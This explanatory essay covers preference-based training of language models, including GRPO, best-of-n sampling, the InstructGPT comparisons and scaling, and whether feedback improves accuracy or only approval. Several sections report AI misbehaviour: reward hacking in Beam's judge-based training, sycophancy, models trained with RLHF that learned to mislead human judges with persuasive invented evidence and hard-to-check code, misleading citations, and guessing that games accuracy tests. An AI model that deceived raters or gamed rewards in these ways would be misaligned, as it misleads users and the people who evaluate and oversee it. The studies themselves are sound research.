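If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore used a variant that keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer in the group. A reward model trained on preferences, though, will usually give four false answers four different scores. GRPO then makes the most appealing false answer more likely, because it only compares each answer with the rest of its group.

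*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of training after pretraining. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer, a language model that grades it against written criteria, or a reward model trained on preferences. When a program checks the answer, some researchers leave out the KL penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* did to let the policy explore more. This is less risky than with a learned reward model, because a correct answer is still correct however unusual the working.

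### Sampling several answers and keeping the best

A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

With four samples, the result for the Canberra example is much the same as under reinforcement learning. If the reward model scores Sydney higher, the user sees "Canberra" only when all four answers are "Canberra", which has a probability of 0.60<sup>4</sup>, or 0.13. If it scores Canberra higher, the user sees "Canberra" unless all four answers are "Sydney", which works out to 97% of the time. Taking more samples moves the first probability closer to 0 and the second closer to 1.

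The drawback is that the policy has to write four answers for every one that a user reads. A developer can eventually stop doing this by using the best answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the policy to write something closer to the best of four in a single attempt.

### Which methods open models use

Two open mathematical models from 2023, WizardMath and Math-Shepherd-Mistral, were trained with PPO. DeepSeek adopted GRPO for DeepSeekMath and later for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose success helped popularize the method. Beam, which Reflection released in November 2026, combines GRPO with best-of-several sampling. To teach Beam to work with long documents, Reflection had another open model write several answers to each task, picked the highest-graded answer for each, and trained Beam to imitate the picked answers that passed a set threshold.

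For open-ended conversation, Beam's reward came from a language model acting as a judge. The judge compared each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model on nine qualities, including correctness. Every two weeks, Reflection collected human judgments of the newest version's answers to 200–300 prompts to keep the judge in line with people's preferences. Reflection also subtracted a penalty for length, because the judge favoured longer answers.

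Reflection added these precautions after its first attempt failed. Beam's ratings in automated comparisons peaked early and then collapsed, as the policy learned to score well without giving better answers. With stronger judges, better comparison answers and extra penalties, the ratings rose throughout training. The automated comparisons predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a rival open model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

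Reflection trained Beam for factual accuracy separately from these preferences, using short questions with known answers. A correct answer received a reward of 1, declining to answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right was above one half. Beam rarely declined at first, and reinforcement learning cannot reward behaviour that never appears, so Reflection began with supervised fine-tuning on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals to answer. The reinforcement learning that followed reduced the number of wrong answers but did not increase the number of right ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that it changed when the model answers but not the model's knowledge.

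## Can feedback stand in for a larger model?

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, people preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of GPT-3, an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, because OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions and had trained it on too little text for its size.

### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, then tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only to imitate example answers. Untuned GPT-3 did worst. A careful prompt improved its win rate, training it to imitate the contractors' answers improved it further, and reinforcement learning improved it again. People preferred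 the smallest InstructGPT, the version trained with reinforcement learning, to the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the careful prompt.

That prompt was a passage placed before the customer's instruction so that GPT-3 would carry it out. Two of the researchers competed to find the best one. Each spent an hour trying out passages, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

The largest InstructGPT also beat every alternative of its own size:

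| Opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | Comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the careful prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after imitating contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks written as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, but both models did worse than the one trained to imitate about 13,000 answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. If so, the kind of examples mattered more than the number.

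The Bradley–Terry formula, which converts win rates into gaps between models' scores, gives a rough estimate of how much the careful prompt contributed. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73, and its 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3 to a gap of 0.90. The prompt therefore closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training. The estimate is rough because the win rates are slightly inconsistent. InstructGPT did slightly better against the imitation-only model than against prompted GPT-3, even though the imitation-only model was the stronger of the two, but the difference is within the margins of error.

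Most of the test prompts came from customers who had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT, and this could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

Fine-tuning also took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning run. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a million billion operations a second. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the total cost, including data collection and experimental runs, was a fraction of GPT-3's, but they didn't give a figure. The low cost was one reason they favoured feedback over larger models for their customers' tasks.

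The 60 petaflop/s-days of fine-tuning come on top of the 3,640 for pretraining, which has to happen first. The large saving comes from using a smaller model. Since every size of GPT-3 was trained on the same amount of text, pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter model should have taken only about 27 petaflop/s-days.

### An earlier test on summaries

OpenAI had already compared feedback with model size in an experiment where the larger model was also fine-tuned for the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The models first learned to imitate the posters' own summaries, and some then went through RLHF based on about 65,000 comparisons.

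Contractors compared each model's summaries of posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, but only 43% of the time for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the human summaries. Size still helped after feedback training. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

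This is a fairer test than the one with GPT-3, because both models had been trained on the task. It also supports a more modest claim, since it covers only a tenfold difference in size and one kind of writing.

The models trained on feedback had an advantage partly because they wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback and the one of the same size trained on imitation alone. After the team adjusted for length, contractors still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

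Contractors also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including accuracy, meaning how far the post supported the summary's statements. Feedback training improved every rating, especially the one for how much of the important information the summary covered. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got the top overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation model's summaries and 23% for the human-written ones. Raters could check accuracy against the post, which is much easier than checking a claim about medicine or history from memory.

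The gains took a lot of computing and labor for such a narrow task. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one AI chip running for a day), and contractors spent thousands of hours making the comparisons. The imitation model learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect as many carefully written ones. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from paying careful people.

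Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 1.8 points.

### What larger size does not fix

Davidson and colleagues concluded from OpenAI's results that the careful prompt improved GPT-3's win rate more than a 130-fold increase in size did. The prompt, which took two hours of trial and error, can't have added much to what GPT-3 knew. It mainly got the model to attempt the task, which extra parameters had not reliably done. So the result doesn't imply that prompting can replace a hundredfold increase in size for every purpose.

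The same explanation probably accounts for much of InstructGPT's advantage. Even a large base model may continue a question instead of answering it, and raters will then prefer a weaker model that attempts an answer. Once both models attempt the task, raters can see the larger one's greater knowledge and skill.

On one task with a clear standard of success, size mattered far more than tuning. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how often models correctly removed offensive words from a sentence:

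| Approximate number of parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

On this task, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time and the largest GPT-3 38.5%, even though InstructGPT had ranked higher in the preference comparison. Tuning slightly helped the two smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. One narrow task can't establish how much model size feedback can replace in general, but it shows that the preferred model isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

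### Too little text for GPT-3's size

The number of parameters also exaggerates how much scale InstructGPT overcame. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and text. They described a base model's loss, its average error in predicting text, with the formula

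loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. Across the GPT-3 family, N grew while D stayed at 300 billion, so only the N term shrank.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version on about 230. The small model in the well-known comparison therefore had plenty of text for its size, while the large one had far too little.

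Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a 175-billion-parameter model needs between 3.7 and 4.2 trillion training tokens, 12 to 14 times as many as GPT-3 got. Their results imply that, with GPT-3's computation budget, OpenAI should have trained a model of roughly 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. That model would have been only about 40 times as large as the smallest InstructGPT, and would probably have done better than GPT-3 in a comparison with it.

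Hoffmann and colleagues tested their theory by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This took the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-3 used about half as much computation as the other two, so only the comparison with Gopher isolates the effect of dividing computation better between parameters and text. That change raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points without any human feedback.

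InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 at most sizes on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but better pretraining also improved results. Without worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. A developer who saw a similar gain after feedback training might credit the feedback for an improvement that more text could also have produced.

A small tuned model might well have won OpenAI's preference test even if GPT-3 had been well trained. Chinchilla was also a base model, and more text would not necessarily have made GPT-3 respond to instructions. But the test would then have compared the small model with a larger one that made good use of its size, which the actual GPT-3 did not.

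Parameter counts have since become an even poorer guide to scale. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024), more than ten times what the rule of thumb recommends and 50 times what GPT-3 had. Developers train small models for longer than the rule suggests because they are cheaper to run. If a small recent model beats a large older one, the extra training text may explain much of the difference.

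### How far a thousand examples can go

Fine-tuning on example answers can get a base model to respond helpfully without comparisons or reinforcement learning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model. They took 750 from existing sources, mostly question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and wrote the other 250 largely themselves, aiming for varied prompts and a consistent style.

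Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models:

| Opponent | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003, trained by OpenAI with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so they are higher than ordinary win rates would be. The models also had different pretraining. LIMA's result against DaVinci003 doesn't show that 1,000 examples work better than RLHF, because LLaMA may have been a better base model. In OpenAI's test, which used the same base model for both methods, reinforcement learning beat imitation alone in 73% of comparisons.

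Still, the result suggests that a strong base model needs little fine-tuning before people like its answers. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

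Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer exchanges from 45.2% to 76.1%. The added examples probably got the model to use an ability it already had, since 30 seem too few to teach it how conversations work. Zhou and colleagues proposed a general version of this explanation, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people.

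The experiments support the hypothesis's claim about style better than its claim about knowledge. Zhou and colleagues measured preference and helpfulness, and did not test whether more feedback could have made the answers more accurate. But the hypothesis fits Reflection's later experience with Beam, where training on factual questions changed when the model answered without changing its knowledge.

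Zhou and colleagues also reported that LIMA, which was fine-tuned on a thousand examples, was less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. They found that writing good examples took a lot of effort and thought the approach would be hard to extend.

### Feedback measured in computation

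Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training computation, makes it possible to compare several kinds of feedback on one scale. Their estimates vary enormously with the test:

| Model and feedback | What the test measured | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, example answers and comparisons | Raters' preference | More than 3,900 |
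| InstructGPT, example answers and comparisons | Truthfulness and summarising (three tests) | More than 130 |
| InstructGPT, example answers and comparisons | Many standard language tests | None |
| WebGPT, browsing examples and comparisons | Truthfulness | More than 220 |
| Mathematics model, people's checks of each step | Problems solved | About 8 |

The figure of 3,900 is much less certain than it looks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that imitation improved the win rate more than a 30-fold increase in size, and reinforcement learning more than a further 130-fold increase, then multiplied the two to get 3,900. A model 3,900 times as large as the smallest InstructGPT would have had about 5 trillion parameters, but the largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion, so the estimate extends far beyond anything OpenAI tested. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining enhancements brings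 diminishing returns, which multiplication ignores. In a footnote to the calculation, they multiply 4 by 130 instead and get 520.

WebGPT's gain is also hard to attribute to feedback. OpenAI gave this version of GPT-3 a web browser, trained it on examples of people using the browser to answer questions, and used a reward model to choose the best of several answers. Looking things up probably accounts for much of the improvement.

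The mathematics estimate is the most relevant to accuracy because the test counted correct solutions. Developers trained verifiers, models that pick the most promising of several attempted solutions. Some verifiers were trained on people's checks of each step, and others on automatic checks of the final answer, which can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Checking each step raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points over checking only the final answer.

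To convert this into computation, Davidson and colleagues compared two models whose verifiers had learned from final answers alone. The larger had used about 200 times as much pretraining computation and solved 72% of the problems, compared with 52% for the smaller. If every equal multiplication of computation adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is worth

200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

times the computation. With only two models to define the trend, this is a rough estimate. It is also tiny beside 3,900, even though people supplied 800,000 judgments.

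Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together indicate the typical size of the gains. Most of the enhancements they reviewed, which also included tools and prompting methods, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in computation would. Enhancements and added computation are still not interchangeable, because more computation tends to improve performance across many tasks at once, while fine-tuning often helps mainly with the tasks it targets.

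Undertraining also inflates these estimates. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this for one of their estimates, based on Google's PaLM, and it also affects any estimate based on GPT-3.

### Progress in algorithms

More recent work estimates how quickly better methods of all kinds reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the improvement in training efficiency at about threefold a year. It discussed fine-tuning and other innovations after initial training separately.

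Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a faster rate, of about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place models and tests on a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the same sigmoid function that reward models use. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope reflects how widely the difficulty of the questions varies. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Capability among the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

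If better methods cut the computation required threefold each year, they would reduce it by a factor of 130 in about four and a half years. At a sixfold annual cut, that would take less than three years. But feedback may have contributed to these savings. Ho and colleagues based their estimate on test scores from finished models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which combine better pretraining with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their estimate therefore can't separate the effect of people's judgments from that of better data or training on problems with checkable answers.

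Kaplan also wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some more capable than any before them, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. He still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

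Kaplan also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so the improvement can't come from reinforcement learning on people's judgments. Neither this measure, which excludes the effect of feedback, nor Ho and colleagues', which combines it with everything else, can show how far feedback has replaced scale.

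## Does feedback make answers more accurate, or only better liked?

The most direct way to tell whether feedback training makes a model more accurate, rather than only better liked, is to test it before and after the training on the same questions with known answers. OpenAI published such comparisons for InstructGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Both models are now outdated, but the comparisons are still useful because they come close to isolating the effect of feedback. Newer models are also trained with rewards for answers that can be checked, which makes the effect of human feedback harder to separate.

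### Made-up facts and common misconceptions

InstructGPT improved most clearly on tasks that supply all the necessary information, such as summarising an article. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors found information that was not in the supplied text in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Feedback suits these tasks because a contractor can check a summary against the article without outside knowledge. But summaries and questions about a supplied text made up only about 7% of customers' prompts. Some of the drop may also have little to do with factual accuracy, because GPT-3 often carried on writing instead of doing the task, and anything it added counted as made up.

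Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but in their results they call the same improvement small.

The claim that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 matches the scores from an automatic judge. OpenAI asked TruthfulQA's 817 questions with three different prompts. On average, 24% of the largest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 50% of the largest InstructGPT's. The description of the improvement as "small" refers to ratings by people, who also rated the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic judge scored that InstructGPT model higher on answers that were both true and informative, but slightly lower on truth alone with two of the three prompts.

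The gain also depended on the prompt. When the prompt contained a few example questions and answers, fine-tuning raised the largest model's score from 25% to 69%. When OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, fine-tuning raised the score only from 24% to 32%. About 30% of InstructGPT's answers to that prompt were true but uninformative.

OpenAI's remedy for lost skills, mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning, worked against truthfulness. These are the shares of true and informative answers with the example questions in the prompt:

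| Parameters | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

For the smallest model, the pretraining text removed nearly three-quarters of the gain. One plausible reason is that ordinary web text repeats the misconceptions TruthfulQA asks about, so more training on it makes the model more likely to repeat them.

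InstructGPT still had some old faults after fine-tuning, such as accepting false premises. When OpenAI asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model offered several theories, one of them attributed to unnamed "experts". Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few of their training prompts contained false premises. The model also became evasive about some easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it. The researchers suspected that this came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility.

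### Losses on standard tests

Feedback training lowered InstructGPT's scores on the reading tests SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and mixing in pretraining text only partly restored them. Results on other public tests were more varied. These are the 175-billion-parameter models' scores without worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a conclusion follow from a passage? (RTE) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
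| Is a text positive or negative? (SST) | 89.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Which continuation makes sense? (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| A series of questions about a text (QuAC) | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The first four scores are percentages of correct answers. The last two measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer, as do the scores on SQuAD and DROP. A correct reply loses points on these tests if it is longer or uses different words, so some of the decline may come from a change in style.

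Answer format seems to explain part of InstructGPT's lower scores. When the prompt included worked examples, which show the model what kind of answer the test requires, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuAD 2.0, level with GPT-3's 69.8. It was still about two points behind on DROP and three on translation, so format doesn't explain the whole gap.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. The prompts contained worked examples, so the base model could attempt the questions without having learned to follow instructions. This removes much of the advantage InstructGPT had over GPT-3 in the preference tests.

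Scores on individual exams changed far more than the average did, with 13 rising and 15 falling. On the exams American students take for college credit, chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. But the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so that fall amounts to four answers. On the longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Scores on three exams for sommeliers, with about 300 to 400 questions each, rose by roughly two to three points.

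Changing the underlying model made much more difference. GPT-3.5, the previous generation, scored 53% on the medical exam and the finished GPT-4 scored 75%. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it was trained, so the gain can't be attributed to scale alone. But OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

TruthfulQA gave a different result. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then brought a large improvement. One of the questions asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A base model has read the proverb many times and has probably also read that old dogs can learn, so feedback needs only to change which of the two it gives as the answer. (OpenAI did not check whether its feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions.)

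Other developers may not get the same benefit. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested several models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and found that accuracy fell by an average of 25% after feedback training with either PPO or DPO. Most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any comparisons. The effect of feedback training on misconceptions therefore seems to depend on the particular examples and judgments used.

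Training after pretraining also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. On a subset of MMLU's exam questions, OpenAI found that the base model was highly calibrated and the finished model much less so. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Researchers usually check this by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. *CARE-RFT* (2026) describes this method with ten attempts at each question.

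One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference among raters into near certainty, as in the Sydney and Canberra example. The model's probabilities then partly reflect how much raters like an answer, so they are a less reliable indication of whether it is correct.

### What raters miss

A confident tone makes errors harder for raters to notice. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers used hidden instructions to make five models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers themselves checked 300 for each type of error.

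The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The crowdworkers' judgments of fact also depended on their overall impression of an answer. When the researchers included answers to a different question, which were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. So asking raters to mark facts separately, instead of giving one overall score, doesn't fully solve the problem.

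Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, perhaps partly because better answers also sound more confident. But at the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command. The researchers took this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. They considered the evidence preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

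Raters may also reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They labelled features of the answers and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. People tended to choose truthful answers, but also answers that matched the user's beliefs and preferences, and this match was consistently among the best predictors of their choice. A reward model trained on this data would probably learn to favour both truthfulness and agreement, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

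*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that this problem is smaller than it first looked. It analyzes three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers endorsed the user's view somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers agreement with a valid claim to a needless objection is rewarding accuracy. The remaining bias can still matter because training can amplify a small preference, and sycophancy became a serious problem in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

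### More approval without more right answers

The studies of raters show which mistakes get into the data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on a reward that reflects such mistakes.

The researchers used two tasks with answers they could check. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. Both models had 7 billion parameters and were trained first on examples and then with reinforcement learning using PPO.

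For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers to such questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study.

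People then judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
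|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the share of people's verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

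The judges were about as careful as before, spending a similar amount of time on the passages and slightly longer on the programs, for which they also wrote a few more tests. But the answers had become harder to fault. Before reinforcement learning, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or made up evidence that was obviously irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as a quotation full of statistics, was more convincing.

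The programs became more tangled, which made them difficult to check by reading. In one case, the later model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set, but a judge's tests had revealed its errors.

The time limits probably made these effects larger. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and judges with more time would have caught more errors. The models were also small by today's standards. But many paid raters also have too little time to work accurately, and Wen and colleagues point out that visitors to rating websites may spend only a minute on a comparison. The results therefore apply most to answers that are too long or too difficult for the rater to check.

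### Rewarding facts directly

Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved, and the answers that were still wrong misled people far less often. So the policy had learned to persuade because the imperfect reward favored persuasive answers, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

When there are no reference answers, developers can try to make a model's claims easier to check. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of its answers, so that contractors could judge whether the passages supported an answer without researching the whole subject. They used about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and 21,500 comparisons of answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

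The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time and, even with the citations removed, to Reddit's top-voted answers 69% of the time. In a separate test, the best of 64 answers beat a single answer from a model trained only to imitate people 68% of the time. Selecting answers with the reward model therefore improved on imitation alone, although raters were judging coherence and usefulness as well as factual accuracy.

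On TruthfulQA, 75% of this version's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. It did better than GPT-3, though much of the gain probably came from the browser.

References also gave the model a new way to earn good ratings for misleading answers, by choosing sources that looked convincing even if they did not represent the evidence fairly. When asked about wishes, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to trust those answers too much. They did not directly measure subtle made-up facts, because contractors found these difficult to spot.

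Another approach is to build preference comparisons from fact checks. Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person. A checker compares each statement with a reliable source and marks the biography with the larger share of supported statements as preferred. DPO can then train the model on this pair as on any other, but the preference no longer depends on a rater's taste. The method needs a trustworthy source. It also needs to reward completeness, because otherwise a biography containing only one safe fact could always be preferred.

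A developer can also reward a model for expressing confidence that matches how often it is right. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained this way with reinforcement learning was better calibrated than GPT-4 when writing biographies.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to express uncertainty, its accuracy also rose, from 71.8% to 76.0%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from about 28 percentage points to 21. As with the careful prompt for GPT-3, a better prompt can provide some of the benefits of training.

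### Tests that reward guessing

Models still make things up, even though developers want them to stop. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They trace such errors first to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their mathematical argument implies that a base model should make up at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

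Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing.

As an invented example, take two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, each has a one in four chance of guessing correctly. One model declines to answer those 40 and the other always guesses:

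| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |

The model that guesses scores higher on the usual measure of accuracy, even though it gives 30 false answers and the other gives none. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy alone would release the one that guesses.

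Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

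When Reflection trained Beam on factual questions, it gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling the result gives 1, 0 and −1, so these rewards are equivalent to the proposed rule with a threshold of 0.5. After this training, Beam gave fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, so someone relying on it would have met fewer falsehoods even though its accuracy hadn't improved.

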